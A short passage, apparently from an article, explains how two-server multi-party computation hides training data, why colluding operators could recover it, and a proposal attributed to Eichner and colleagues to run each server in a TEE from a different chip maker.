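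Each server receives only random numbers, so neither can determine alone whether a hidden sum is negative. The servers therefore have to exchange extra messages every time the network replaces negative values with zero, and also when they multiply two hidden numbers, which training requires. If the organisations that run the servers collude, they can add their shares together and read all the hidden numbers.

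Eichner and colleagues see multi-party computation as something that could protect clients' data in their system if a TEE fails. If two companies each ran one of the servers inside a TEE, using chips from different makers, an attacker would have to break both TEEs to read a client's data.
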